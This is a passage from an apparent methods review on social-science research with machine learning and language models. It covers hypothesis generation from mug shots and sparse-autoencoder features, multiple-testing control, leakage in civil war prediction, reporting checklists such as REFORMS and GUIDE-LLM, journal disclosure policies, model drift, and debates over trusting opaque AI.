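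Asking the model for its reason before the label does not solve the problem. The label can then depend on the written reasoning, but something left out of the reasoning may have influenced both. Suppose the researcher submits two versions of an essay that differ only in whether the pupil works in a "workshop" or a "classroom". The model might write a thoughtful paragraph about the pupil's attitude each time and reach opposite labels without mentioning the changed word. Someone who read only one of the answers would find nothing wrong with it.

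Consistency between a model's answers and its reasons is also weak evidence. Desai and colleagues cite researchers who checked whether a model's simulated survey responses matched its explanations of them. A mismatch would be a warning sign, but a match could mean only that the same model produced two texts that fit together.

Tai and Li treat a model's stated reasons only as supplementary information and trace errors by comparing the text, the codebook and the labels. A stated reason can still suggest what to test. If the model cites a sentence about skipping mathematics, the researcher can delete the sentence and see whether the label changes. She should also change details that the model did not mention, such as the pupil's name or the type of school, because the model may be using them as a shortcut.

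## Finding new hypotheses in text and images

A researcher can validate a measure of disengagement only after she has thought of disengagement. Pupils' essays may contain other signs of who will drop out that no teacher or scholar has noticed. A model that predicts dropout from the essays may rely on those signs, and explaining the model can reveal them. The explanation can meet a lower standard here than in the studies of TikTok and broadband, because it only has to suggest something worth testing. If the suggestion is wrong, a test should expose it, provided that the search that produced the suggestion doesn't distort the test. Slides from a 2026 meeting of the NBER, an American organisation for economic research, recommend that economists use machine learning to discover what to measure, then analyse it with their usual tools.

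### What judges respond to in a face

*Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation* (Ludwig and Mullainathan, 2024) studies judges in Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, who decide soon after an arrest whether a defendant waits for trial in jail or at home. By law, the decision should depend on the risk that the defendant will flee or be arrested again.

They trained one model on all the information they had and another on only the pixels of the defendant's mug shot. The first had an AUC of 0.780 and the second 0.625, where 0.5 is guessing. By this measure, the photograph alone carries (0.625 − 0.5) / (0.780 − 0.5) = 45% of the predictable signal. Measured by explained variance, the share is 27%, but the first model explains only 11% of the variation in judges' decisions and the second 3%. Even so, judges jailed the quarter of defendants with the highest predicted risk of detention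 20.4 percentage points more often than the quarter with the lowest, compared with a gap of only 4.8 points between people arrested for violent and non-violent crimes.

To test whether the model had only rediscovered known prejudices, Ludwig and Mullainathan measured how much of the variation in its predictions they could explain with gender, age, race, skin tone, ratings of attractiveness, competence, dominance and trustworthiness, and people's guesses about whom the judge would jail. Together these explained 22.3%, and gender alone explained 19.5%, so the model relied mostly on features that had not yet been identified.

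Ludwig and Mullainathan used a model that generates realistic faces to alter a mug shot until the predicted risk of detention rose or fell. Attributing the prediction to individual pixels would not have supplied a hypothesis, since a pixel has no meaning by itself. Their method produces a counterfactual explanation in pictures, a pair of faces that are as alike as possible except in predicted risk. Two real mug shots would differ in many ways that have nothing to do with detention.

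The two economists left interpreting the pairs to paid participants, because they might have read their own ideas into the faces. The participants guessed which face in each pair had the higher predicted risk and were told whether they were right. Their accuracy rose from slightly above 50% to nearly 70%. They then described the difference between the faces, and more than 30% of them named being "well groomed", according to Bocconi University. Other people rated real mug shots for grooming, and their ratings correlated with the model's predictions. Ludwig and Mullainathan then made new pairs that did not differ in grooming, and participants named a second feature, a wide or round face, which the article calls "heavy-faced".

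Grooming accounted for only a fraction of the model's signal, so they looked for a second feature and found one in how heavy-faced a defendant looked. The two features explain far more of the model's predictions than the known variables do, apart from gender. They also predict judges' decisions. The detention rate was 5.5 percentage points lower for the most well-groomed quarter of defendants than for the least well-groomed, and 7 points lower for the most heavy-faced quarter than for the least heavy-faced. Staff at a public defender's office and a legal aid society had not known about either pattern.

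None of this proves that judges respond to grooming, because a dishevelled defendant may also behave differently in court. Ludwig and Mullainathan found that the features did not seem to be mere proxies for substance abuse, mental illness or poverty. They also ran an experiment in which participants acting as judges saw criminal records beside randomly altered faces. Participants more often jailed defendants whose faces had been made less groomed or less heavy. Because the alterations were random, other differences between defendants can't explain this result. But the participants were not judges, and Ludwig and Mullainathan leave causation in real courtrooms to later research, so grooming is still only a possible explanation of how judges decide.

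Putting the pattern into words lets researchers test it in other settings. If grooming sways judges, for example, it may also sway parole boards or employers. A list of defendants with high scores gives them no hypothesis to test elsewhere. The need for words also limits the procedure, because participants can name only what they already have a concept for.

### Turning text into labelled concepts

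Language models represent a passage of text as a long list of numbers, called an embedding, that contains much information about the passage's meaning. People can't interpret the individual numbers because each one mixes many concepts. Researchers can use a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites the list so that people can interpret more of it.

Any autoencoder has two parts. An encoder turns the original numbers x into new numbers z, and a decoder tries to recover x from z:

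z = encoder(x), x̂ = decoder(z)

Training minimises the squared difference between x and x̂. A sparse autoencoder may have many more numbers in z than in x, but for any one passage it sets all but a few of them to zero. *Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026) explains that the design rests on the idea that a large collection of texts covers many concepts while a single sentence contains few. Because so few numbers can be nonzero for each passage, the network often uses each one for a single concept. "I skipped maths again to look after my brother" might activate numbers for missing lessons, mathematics and caring for siblings, and leave thousands of others at zero. Each number in z is a feature, and researchers can use it as an input to another model.

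The features come without names. To label a feature, researchers give a language model some passages that activate the feature strongly and some that do not, and ask what the first group has in common. Labels for features found in US Congress speeches included "Tax cuts or benefits for the wealthy" and "A person named Katie or Kathryn".

A researcher can train a sparse autoencoder on a large collection, or use an existing one if she has only a few hundred survey answers. In Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026), *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, a "reader" language model processes each text, and an existing sparse autoencoder with 65,536 features records which concepts appear in it. The text can come from a person or another model.

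### From concepts to hypotheses

Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, use these features to find out what in a text predicts an outcome, such as clicks on a headline. Their method, HypotheSAEs, has three steps, and a test follows:

1. **Encode.** Train a sparse autoencoder on the embeddings of all the texts, without using the outcome.
2. **Select.** Predict the outcome from the features with a lasso, a regression that minimises (1/N) Σᵢ (yᵢ − Σⱼ βⱼzᵢⱼ)² + λ Σⱼ |βⱼ|. The penalty λ forces most coefficients to zero and leaves a short list of features.
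3. **Label.** Have a language model describe each selected feature. Each description is a hypothesis, such as "headlines that mention surprise get more clicks".
4. **Test.** Mark new texts for the described concept, and check whether the marks predict the outcome.

The last step has to use the description, because a feature may predict clicks while its label does not. Movva and colleagues prove how much can go wrong. Let the outcome lie between 0 and 1, and let S be the difference in its average between texts with and without something. Then

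S(label) ≥ S(feature) − δ

δ = (1 − the lower of precision and recall) / (the lower share of texts without the label or without the feature)

Precision and recall measure how well the label and the feature pick out the same texts. Suppose a feature is active in 5% of pupils' essays, and the dropout rate of those pupils is 30 points higher than that of the others. If the label also applies to 5% of essays, with precision and recall of 90%, δ is 0.1 / 0.95, or about 11 points, so the dropout rates of pupils with and without the label must differ by at least 19 points. With precision and recall of 60%, δ is 42 points, which is more than the original 30-point difference, so the theorem doesn't guarantee any difference between the two groups.

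Movva and colleagues tried the method on headlines, speeches in Congress and restaurant reviews. Of its 60 hypotheses, 45 were statistically significant, compared with at most 24 for each of three other methods. It was also more than ten times faster and cheaper than recent methods that rely on language models throughout. Headlines that mention surprise or shock got more engagement, and those with a question for the reader got less. In the speeches, Republicans spoke more about illegal immigration, and Democrats criticised tax breaks for the wealthy.

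Some of these findings are less useful than their statistical significance suggests. Restaurant reviews that mention plans to return come with higher ratings, but a good meal presumably explains both the plans and the rating.

A predictive concept can also reflect who is speaking. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (Xu, Liu and Ai, 2026) cites a study in which talk of national parks predicted a politician's party only because public land is unevenly spread across the states. Suppose western and eastern states each supply 1,000 speeches, and Republicans give 70% of the western speeches and 30% of the eastern ones. Each party mentions parks in 40% of its western speeches and 5% of its eastern ones. Overall, 29.5% of Republican speeches mention parks, compared with 15.5% of Democratic ones, although the parties do not differ within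 either region.

Xu and colleagues change the selection step of HypotheSAEs to remove such differences, which a method that ignores the covariates can do little about. The researcher names the covariates, here region, and subtracts the regional average from each feature and from the outcome before running the lasso. She also gives more weight to texts from small groups so that large groups do not dominate the results. In tests on bill summaries with known differences, where the relevant topics were rare in one of the two collections, this raised the F1 score for recovering them from 0.23 to 0.53, compared with 0.68 for an ideal benchmark.

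Subtracting averages works only if a difference has the same direction in every group. When the researchers built data in which the difference reversed after 2011, the averages cancelled out. Only their second method, which adds the product of each feature and each covariate to the lasso, recovered the differences. Experts who judged results from Congress and from mathematics lessons found the hypotheses from the new methods more useful than those that only the original method produced.

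Choosing covariates poses the same risk as choosing controls in double machine learning. A researcher who compares the parties only within policy topics removes the difference in which topics they discuss, which may be the difference she was looking for.

### Ten thousand tests at once

A lasso can discard a concept that an experiment changed substantially if the concept explains little of the overall variation. Carlson (2025, new draft November 2026) therefore tests every concept in *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data*. A language model with an existing sparse autoencoder reads each survey answer and records which of about 10,000 concepts appear in it. The researcher then states one hypothesis per concept, for example that an experiment did not change how often people mention politics.

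If the experiment changed nothing, testing 10,000 concepts at the 5% level would still produce about 500 significant results, and a researcher could build a theory on a few of them. The problem remains when some effects are real. In Carlson's example, the experiment changes 100 concepts and the tests detect them all, but the other 9,900 concepts add 495 false positives, so 83% of the 595 "discoveries" are false.

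The best-known remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests, so that each result has to pass a threshold of 0.0005%. This keeps the chance of even one false discovery below 5%, but it misses many real effects. Someone looking for hypotheses can usually live with a few mistakes. Carlson's procedure lets her choose a small number k and guarantees, in large samples, that

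Pr(k or more false discoveries) ≤ 5%

With k = 5, she can be fairly confident that the list contains no more than four. The threshold comes from a simulation:

1. Calculate a test statistic for each concept, such as the difference between the treatment and control groups divided by its standard error.
2. Draw a random number with mean zero for each participant. Multiply the participant's deviations from the average by it, and recalculate all the statistics. They now vary only by chance, but concepts that tend to appear together still do so.
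3. Record the fifth largest statistic, ignoring signs. Repeat many times, and find the value that it exceeds in only 5% of repetitions.
4. Count every concept whose real statistic is above this value as a discovery. Further rounds can lower the threshold and add more.

Carlson proves that this works even when there are far more concepts than participants, as long as k stays small. Researchers can check their choice by randomly assigning people to imaginary treatment groups, since any discovery is then false.

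She can also limit the share of false discoveries instead of their number. If k = 5 yields 162 discoveries, she can add the next 13 strongest results and still be 95% confident that no more than a tenth of the 175 are false. Even if all 13 are false, along with 4 of the original 162, that makes 17 of 175, or 9.7%.

The sparse autoencoder learned its concepts from other texts, so the list of hypotheses exists before anyone looks at the answers. Carlson can therefore search and test on the same data, whereas HypotheSAEs requires new texts for the test.

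Only the discoveries receive labels. One language model reads the answers in which a concept is most active and describes the concept. Another reads answers kept out of the analysis and judges whether the description applies. The label's score is the share of these answers on which the judgement matches the sparse autoencoder, and Carlson regards anything above 0.75 as well interpreted. That standard is too easy to meet for rare concepts. If a concept appears in 5% of answers, a label that never applied would score 0.95. Carlson defines precision and recall, which would make this failure visible, but does not report them for the applications.

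### Three economics studies reanalysed

Carlson applied the framework to four experiments from three published studies. There are fewer than 10,000 concepts because some never appeared in the answers.

| Experiment | Texts analysed | Concepts tested | Discoveries with k = 1 | Discoveries with k = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflation: reading an expert's account | 758 | 5,420 | 106 | 162 |
| Inflation: reading a news article | 673 | 5,548 | 3 | 17 |
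| Opposing a cause after reading evidence | 879 | 4,697 | 5 | 15 |
| Writing an email with ChatGPT | 138 | 5,435 | 46 | 128 |

In the first study, Peter Andre and colleagues gave some Americans an account in which an expert blamed the inflation of 2021 and 2022 on pent-up demand after the pandemic. The next day, they asked people to explain the inflation in their own words. Using 16 hand-coded categories, they found that mentions of pent-up demand rose by 37.8 percentage points and mentions of the energy crisis fell by 7.9. Carlson's framework detected a rise of nearly the same size for a concept labelled with words like "consumer", "demand" and "spending".

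It found falls in concepts about the war in Ukraine and about other countries, but not in any energy concept. Carlson suggests that the account had turned people's attention from global causes to domestic ones. The hypothesis is reasonable, but the failure to detect a fall in energy concepts only weakly supports it. With more than 5,000 tests, the significance threshold is so strict that a real fall of 8 points could easily miss it.

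The framework also found increases that the hand-coded categories had missed, in words about greed and in phrases about President Biden taking office. Carlson's interpretation is that an account centred on the United States strengthened domestic explanations people already held. The statistical guarantee covers the increases but not this interpretation, which was made after seeing them and needs its own experiment. In the other inflation experiment, people read either an article of their choice about inflation or one about tourist attractions in Miami. The framework again found more talk of supply and demand, and also more mentions of labour shortages.

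The second study, by Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues, concerned people who publicly oppose a popular cause. Participants saw a tweet by someone who had joined a campaign against defunding the police either before or after reading an article with evidence, and wrote why they thought the person had joined. When the person had read the article first, a concept for citing the *Washington Post* appeared 14.8 points more often. Concepts for academic authority and for being persuaded by arguments rose by nearly 10 and just over 7 points. Bursztyn and colleagues had run additional experiments to investigate these last two possibilities, so it is encouraging that the framework reached the same ideas from a single open question.

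In the third study, Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang gave half of a group of professionals access to ChatGPT, which cut the time they spent on writing tasks by 40% and raised their grades by 18%. Carlson used emails by managers and human resources staff to study how the writing had changed. Access to ChatGPT increased reassuring and collaborative language, reduced exclamation marks and informal words, and led more people to write that they hope the email "finds you well". Three of the 128 discoveries are about that phrase, so there are fewer than 128 distinct findings.

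Access to ChatGPT was assigned at random, so these are effects of access. They do not show which changes to the emails led to the higher grades. A researcher could test whether reassuring phrases did by adding or removing them at random and having the emails graded again. The quality of the labels is also less certain in this experiment, because only about 30 emails were available to score them. With so few emails, a score of 0.75 has a margin of error of roughly 0.15 either way.

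### Doubts about machine-labelled concepts

A label is a guess about what activates a feature, and language models produce plausible guesses even for features with no clear meaning. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, counts a label as weakly supported if the only evidence for it is texts that activate the feature. Better evidence comes from using the label to predict which unseen texts will activate the feature, as in Carlson's scores. The best evidence comes from testing the label on texts chosen to be difficult, such as essays about sadness for a feature labelled "disengagement". The survey also describes work showing that one label can fit several unrelated features, and that models with random, untrained components sometimes get similar interpretability scores to trained ones. A good average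 score therefore doesn't show that the features reflect anything a model has learned.

Existing labels can be particularly poor on a new kind of text. Jiang and colleagues had to relabel the 200 features that differed most between their collections before they could interpret the results. Carlson writes new labels from the researcher's own data for the same reason.

A feature can also be inactive when its concept is present. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe features that activate in place of the feature for a broader concept. A text about a president's energy policy might activate a feature for the president but not the one for politics. An experiment that made people name the president more often could then appear to reduce talk of politics.

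The features may also depend on the training run. A 2025 paper by Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose, cited in both *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) and *Beyond SAEs* (2026), is titled "Sparse autoencoders trained on the same data learn different features". The autoencoder's settings also affect which features it finds. In a simulation with 128 known features, reported by Lamsiyah and colleagues, one common design recovered 98% of them when it kept 20 features active per input and 23% when it kept 50. Carlson replies that features show some similarity across different types of language model, which would make it hard to get a desired result by switching autoencoders.

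Instability is a serious problem for anyone who claims to have found the true units of a language model's computation. It matters less for finding hypotheses, because a hypothesis from an unreliable source can still pass a fair test. But a researcher cannot treat the list of concepts as complete, because another autoencoder might find some that the first one missed. She should repeat the search with at least one other autoencoder and report what changes.

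### Known and unknown concepts

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) report the most discouraging evidence in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*. They tested two sets of classifiers on 113 text classification tasks, such as judging whether a tweet is happy or a name belongs to a basketball player. One set used a language model's internal numbers directly, and the other used the features of a sparse autoencoder. Being able to choose from both sets, rather than only the first, did not consistently improve results, even when training data were scarce, unbalanced or mislabelled. The sparse autoencoder classifiers often did worse when the test texts differed from the training texts.

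Its labels helped to show why. In a task to detect the phrase "living room", one of the eight features that differed most between the two classes had a label about objects and materials in scientific experiments. Keeping only the most relevant feature improved performance on altered texts. A researcher who had read all eight labels as hypotheses would have mistaken an accident of the data for a finding.

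Peng and colleagues, the five researchers who developed HypotheSAEs, accept the negative results but argue that they concern a different task. A researcher who wants to detect happiness in tweets already knows which concept she is looking for, so she can ask a language model or train an ordinary classifier. These methods have an advantage because a sparse autoencoder loses some information when it rewrites the original numbers. But a researcher who wants to know what distinguishes popular headlines has no concept to give them, and a sparse autoencoder can supply thousands of candidates. These concepts are "unknown" only in the sense that she did not know which one would answer her question. Surprise, for example, is a familiar concept, but few people may have guessed that it predicts clicks.

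Jiang and colleagues provide some independent support. They hid ten texts with odd combinations, such as Croatian writing full of emojis, among 990 ordinary ones. Their method found the combinations, while a language model asked to look for correlations found them only some of the time, depending on the order of the texts. Their method also cost one-eighth to one-half as much as using language models alone when comparing the responses of different language models.

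Distinguishing detection from discovery answers only some of the criticism. Kantamneni and colleagues also tried sparse autoencoders on tasks that resemble discovery, including finding spurious correlations and faulty labels in data sets. The results looked promising, but simple methods achieved much the same. Peng and colleagues are right that poor detection does not rule out useful discovery, but each claim of usefulness still needs a comparison with simpler tools.

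Their argument also implies that a researcher should change tools after a search succeeds. Once she suspects that essays about caring for relatives predict dropout, the concept is known, and the evidence from the 113 tasks applies. She can define the concept, label new essays with the classifier that agrees best with careful hand coding, and test the prediction on pupils whose data were not used in the search.

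## What to disclose so that others can check the finding

Readers of a finished article cannot see whether the researcher kept those pupils' data out of the search, so they have to trust her or examine her files. "Transparency" can mean at least four things here: open data and code, a documented procedure, access to the model, and an understanding of how the model works.

Suppose a researcher uses a classifier to find signs of disengagement in pupils' essays. She could offer any one of the four without the others:

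- She posts her essays, labels and scripts. But the scripts call a commercial model that the company has since withdrawn, and she doesn't explain how she chose the prompt or why she left out some pupils.
- She documents every step in a long appendix, but the essays are confidential and she shares neither her code nor her model.
- She puts her neural network on a website where anyone can enter an essay and get a label, but doesn't reveal how she trained it.
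- She explains that the classifier looks for five signs, such as complaints of boredom, and flags essays with at least three. Readers can follow this, but a company owns the word lists that detect the signs, so nobody else can run the classifier.

SHAP and similar methods provide some of the last kind of transparency. They are a poor substitute for open data and code, because an explanation of a model may not reveal a mistake the researcher made in preparing the data.

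### Leakage in civil war prediction

In machine learning, leakage is a false relationship between the features and the outcome that comes from how researchers collected, sampled or prepared the data. It makes a model look more accurate than it is. Kapoor and Narayanan (2022), in *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, gathered reviews from 17 fields that had found such errors, affecting 329 papers in total. They distinguish eight types, which fall into three groups:

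- The training and test data are not fully separate. For example, a researcher picks the most predictive features using all the pupils, including those in the test set.
- A feature gives away the outcome. A dropout model might include the date on which the school closed a pupil's file.
- The test data do not represent the population in the claim. A researcher might test on pupils from earlier years than those used for training, or on the same pupils a term later.

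Kapoor and Narayanan then looked for leakage in research on predicting civil wars, where several articles had reported that complex models far outperformed logistic regression. They found 15 recent papers that tested their models on separate data, 12 of which shared complete code and data. Four of the 12 contained leakage, and only those four claimed that complex models performed better.

Muchlinski and colleagues (2016) used a random forest. More than 95% of the values in their test data were missing, and 70 of the 90 variables had no recorded values. They filled the gaps with software that used both the training data and the test data, including the test outcomes.

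Suppose, for example, that the software fills in a pupil's missing absence record with a figure typical of pupils with the same outcome, 30 days for those who left school and 8 for those who stayed. A filled-in value of 30 then reveals that the pupil left. A random forest can learn to pick out values very close to 30. A logistic regression gains less, because its predicted risk can only rise or only fall as absence increases.

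Colaresi and Mahmood (2017) and Wang (2019) reused the filled-in training data. Kaufman and colleagues (2019) instead included features that recorded the war itself, such as its estimated duration. Kapoor and Narayanan corrected these errors and reran the models.

| Study and measure | Best complex model: reported, then corrected | Best logistic regression: reported, then corrected |
|---|---|---|
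| Muchlinski and colleagues, AUC | 0.94, then 0.64 | 0.90, then 0.68 |
| Colaresi and Mahmood, AUC | 0.91, then 0.75 | 0.77, then 0.79 |
| Wang, AUC | 0.94, then 0.82 | 0.80, then 0.81 |
| Kaufman and colleagues, accuracy | 0.990, then 0.974 | 0.987, then 0.972 |

The largest lead the complex models kept was 0.01, in Wang's study. That lead disappeared when Kapoor and Narayanan trained the models on the years before 1988 and tested them on later ones. In the last study, predicting that each country would repeat the previous year's outcome was right 97.5% of the time, slightly more often than any of the complex models.

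Leakage can also corrupt explanations. The most important feature in Muchlinski and colleagues' random forest was agricultural exports as a share of a country's economy. About half the values of this feature were missing from the original training data, and the values that software filled in for cases of war did not overlap with those it filled in for cases of peace. A researcher could have described the model accurately and still based a theory of farm exports and war on filled-in values.

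According to Kapoor and Narayanan, nobody could have found any of these errors by reading the articles. Finding them required the code and data, but sharing these had not been enough to expose the errors earlier. Two published critiques of Muchlinski and colleagues had missed the problem, and one of them, Wang's article, reused the filled-in data.

### The REFORMS checklist

*REFORMS* (Kapoor, Cantrell and colleagues, 2023) offers a checklist for studies that use a model's performance as evidence for a scientific claim. Nineteen researchers from computer science, social science, biomedicine and other fields agreed on its 32 items, which form eight modules. The final version appeared in 2024.

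| Module | Items | What researchers report |
|---|---|---|
| Study goals | 3 | The population the claim covers, why they chose it, and why they used machine learning |
| Computational reproducibility | 5 | The exact data and code, the computing set-up, instructions, and a script that produces every result |
| Data quality | 7 | Where the data came from, how they define the outcome, how much is missing, and why the sample represents the population |
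| Preprocessing | 3 | Which cases they excluded, how they handled impossible values, and every change to the raw data |
| Modelling | 6 | Every model they trained, how they tuned, tested and chose among them, and why the baselines are fair |
| Data leakage | 3 | Why no test information reached the training stage, how they handled duplicates and related cases, and why each feature is legitimate |
| Metrics and uncertainty | 3 | The measures of performance, their uncertainty, and the reasons for any statistical tests |
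| Generalizability | 2 | Evidence that the result holds elsewhere, and where they expect it to fail |

Muchlinski and colleagues did not mention in their article that 95% of the test values were missing. The data quality module would have required them to report that figure, and the leakage module to justify how they filled the gaps. An author can still complete a checklist wrongly, and Kapoor and Narayanan say of a similar form they designed that reviewers cannot verify the answers without the code and data.

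There is some evidence that checklists change behaviour. About half the papers submitted to a leading machine learning conference in 2018 came with code and data. After the conference introduced a checklist the next year, more than three quarters did, although the conference only recommended sharing them. Other changes in the field may have contributed.

None of the checklist's 32 items concerns explanation methods, so a researcher could complete it and still present a SHAP ranking as a list of causes, or fail to report which kind of Shapley value she calculated.

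### What journals require

Some leading journals now run authors' code before they publish an article. The American Economic Association's *Data and Code Availability Policy* (February 2026 version) requires authors to deposit their data and all the code that cleans and analyses them in a trusted repository, along with a file that gives instructions, software versions and expected running times. If the data are confidential, authors must still publish the code and explain how others can apply for access. The policy generally does not accept a promise to provide data "upon request" if the authors decide who gets them. That rule is sensible, because in a study of 1,792 biomedical papers with such promises, cited by Kapoor, Cantrell and colleagues, 93% of the authors did not provide the data.

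Political Analysis (2025), a methods journal, formally accepts an article only after its replication team has verified the results. Authors must set random seeds, and the journal encourages them to test whether the results depend on the seed. If they used human coders to help collect the data, they also deposit the coders' instructions and original answers. But *Data and Code Availability in Political Science Publications from 1995 to 2022* reports that rules on sharing are common at the most visible journals but not widespread overall.

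Checking a finding takes a lot of work. When David Liu and Matthew Salganik edited a special issue on the Fragile Families Challenge, they spent 13 months trying to reproduce the results of 12 articles and succeeded with seven. Even installing the right versions of the software was difficult.

The American Journal of Political Science's *AJPS AI Policy*, updated in August 2026, covers language models, unlike the economists' policy and the *Political Analysis* guidelines. Authors must declare any AI tool that shaped the research, including tools that collected data, wrote code or helped with the design. They must name the tool and its task, describe how far people checked the output, and give the version and approximate dates of use when available. The editors can reject a manuscript if its authors don't disclose this. But the policy doesn't require prompts or error rates, so an author could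 comply fully and still leave readers unable to judge the labels.

### Checklists for language models

In January 2026, the organisers of a conference roundtable wrote in BYU's *SPSA 2026* (2026) that political scientists still lacked a set of best practices for validating generative AI. A checklist for reporting, GUIDE-LLM, appeared in *Nature Human Behaviour* in July 2026. Feuerriegel, Barrie and colleagues, in *A reporting checklist for large language models in behavioural science*, developed it in two rounds of voting by up to 80 experts, and kept the items that more than two thirds of them supported. Its 14 items cover:

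- what the researchers used the model for, and how much of the work it did without human involvement
- the exact version, date and means of access, settings, any customisation, and whether the model kept a memory of earlier sessions
- the exact prompts, including any system-wide instructions
- how the researchers handled personal data
- how people validated the outputs, and how the researchers processed them afterwards
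- the code that called the model
- funding and other ties, including free access to models or computing

A study may need several checklist entries. The completed checklist for *Practicing with Language Models Cultivates Human Empathic Communication* (2026) lists three uses, including the characters participants practised with and an AI coach that gave them feedback.

Some proposed items fell short of the two-thirds threshold and became optional, including comparing the results with those of other models, assessing bias that could affect the conclusions, and considering whether the model had seen the test material in training. This matters because researchers can report their exact prompt and model version without revealing that another prompt would have reversed the finding. To address this, *Arti-"fickle" Intelligence* (2025) recommends that political scientists summarise, in a supplement,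 the other models, prompts and settings they tried. Researchers could still hide failed attempts, but only by lying about what they tried.

*TaMPERing with Large Language Models* (2025), a guide for public administration research, adds that readers should be able to easily find what data the model received and how the researchers cleaned its output. If a model returns "unclear" for 8% of essays and the researcher counts them all as engaged, that decision could affect the finding more than the prompt does.

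### Models that change or disappear

Recording a model's version helps others check a finding only while that version is available. Feuerriegel and colleagues point out that companies need not disclose changes to commercial models and can withdraw access without notice. The same model may behave differently on a website and through a programming interface, because hidden instructions and safety filters differ. Randomness is controlled by a setting called temperature, but setting it to zero does not guarantee identical answers, and some newer models do not let users set it.

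A researcher can test for such changes by saving 500 essays with their labels and submitting them again. If 10 labels differ the next day and 60 differ six months later, the model or something around it has probably changed, since chance alone altered only about 10. She can then compare the new labels with the human ones to see whether the error rates have changed too.

Journals could require open models, whose weights anyone can download. Other researchers could run an archived copy years later, apply it to new texts and study its internal activity. A university can also run an open model on its own computers, without sending pupils' essays elsewhere.

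However, a commercial model may label more accurately than an open one. Baumann and colleagues found that small models led to wrong conclusions more often than the best models did, so if a rule requiring open models pushed researchers towards weaker ones, it could make results easier to repeat but less often correct. Large open models need expensive hardware, and downloading a model's weights does not reveal its training data. A strict rule would also prevent studies of the commercial chatbots that people use.

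Testing whether a finding holds across models may also be a better goal than exact repetition, because a finding about pupils should not depend on one company's product. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) holds that the most meaningful replication is for independent teams to run the same test on different families of models and on later versions. The research institute Data & Society's *Response to ASAP RFI Comment June 27 2025* (2025) proposes shared repositories of reference outputs and agreed standards for how much outputs may vary.

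Requiring open models in every study seems too strict. If a commercial model only supplied labels, the researcher can archive them with a hand-coded sample, and others can recalculate the error rates and correct the estimates even after the model is no longer available. The case for an open model is much stronger when a study reports explanations of the model itself, because others have to run the model to recalculate SHAP values or test how its output changes when "workshop" is replaced with "classroom".

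### Answering for an opaque model

Scientists constantly depend on colleagues' work that they cannot check. Many philosophers conclude that science needs trust, which goes further than relying on something that usually works. A colleague who invents data betrays the scientists who depend on it, rather than merely disappointing them as a broken thermometer would. In this view, only someone who can answer for their actions can properly be trusted, so a scientist who uses an instrument she does not understand is trusting the people who built it.

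Koskinen (2023), in *We Have No Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science*, argues that opaque AI breaks this chain. Some systems are so complex that nobody, including their developers, can know everything relevant to how they reach a result. They may also involve value judgments for which nobody can take informed responsibility. A good record of accuracy would justify relying on such a system, but there would still be no person to trust.

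Peters (2024), in *Science Based on Artificial Intelligence Need not Pose a Social Epistemological Problem*, replies that people can take responsibility for a tool without fully understanding it, because they can design, monitor and control it so that it is reliable and follows accepted procedures. Parents, for example, are usually liable for damage by a three-year-old, although nobody understands every process in the child's brain. Koskinen answered that developers can be morally or legally responsible for a system without being able to vouch for its results as knowledge. This seems right about the parents, since being liable for a child does not make the child a dependable source.

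Peters has a better argument, which is that human minds are also opaque. A coder who labels an essay may not know everything that influenced her. If trust required a full account of the process, no scientist could be trusted either. Koskinen responded that a researcher must be able to describe, on request, the criteria behind individual classifications. Peters replies in *Living with Uncertainty* (2024) that such descriptions may be rationalisations, and that explanation methods can provide comparable reasons for a model's output. Peters would check those reasons by masking the highlighted features, altering inputs and comparing several explanation methods.

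The comparison with human minds does show that complete transparency is too much to demand. Peters is more optimistic about SHAP and LIME than the results of Bilodeau and colleagues justify, but altering the inputs is a sound check. Peters also expects developers to involve scientists in designing and updating a model, and to monitor and constrain it so that it stays reliable. A sociologist who uses a commercial language model usually has no part in its design and may not find out when it changes. So although opaque models can meet Peters's conditions in principle, many of those that social scientists use probably do not.

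How much this matters depends on the claim. A researcher who can vouch for her codebook, hand-coded sample and measured error rates has enough to support an estimate of how many pupils are disengaged, but she can't say with the same confidence why a particular pupil's essay received its label.

It is still an open philosophical question whether a model's predictions can be scientific knowledge if the model does not reveal the principles behind them. *The Epistemology of AI-driven Science* (2025) argues that AlphaFold's predictions of protein structures do qualify.

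### A model disclosure statement

The statement below is for an invented study. A researcher uses a language model to label essays by 20,000 pupils, then trains boosted trees on those labels and school records to predict dropout. She uses SHAP to rank the features. The items in the statement combine parts of REFORMS and GUIDE-LLM with details about the explanation that neither checklist requires.

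| Item | Disclosure | What a reviewer could check |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Disengagement helps to predict dropout among pupils who entered ninth grade in one state in 2021. The study makes no causal claim. | Whether the title, abstract and policy advice stay within this claim |
| Data | 100 schools; 1,200 pupils without essays are excluded. The records are confidential, but the code and an artificial copy of the data are public. | Whether the excluded pupils dropped out more often, and whether the code runs |
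| Essay classifier | An open language model, with archived weights, exact prompt, settings and dates of use | Whether a new run on the artificial essays gives the same labels |
| Alternatives | Results from three other prompts and two other models are in the appendix. | Whether the finding depends on the chosen prompt or model |
| Validation | Two people coded 1,000 random essays. Error rates appear separately for vocational and academic schools. | Whether the coders agreed, and whether errors could create a false difference between school types |
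| Separation | 80 schools for training and 20 for testing. Only training schools supplied the information used to fill gaps. | Whether the code divides the schools before it fills gaps or selects features |
| Features | A list with the date of each measurement, none later than the end of ninth grade | Whether any feature records dropout or a consequence of it |
| Performance | AUC of 0.78 on the test schools (95% interval 0.75 to 0.81), and 0.76 for a logistic regression with the same features | Whether the saved predictions give these figures, and whether the complex model was worth using |
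| SHAP | Marginal values for the predicted log odds, compared with 1,000 random training pupils. The software version, seed and coding of each feature are in the code. | Whether the values can be reproduced, and whether the text interprets them as facts about the model |
| Stability | Disengagement ranked between second and fifth in 50 retrained models. | Whether the article claims a more exact rank than this |
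| Responsibility | One named author answers for the models. A technology company donated computing time. | Whom to ask about errors, and whether the donor has an interest in the result |

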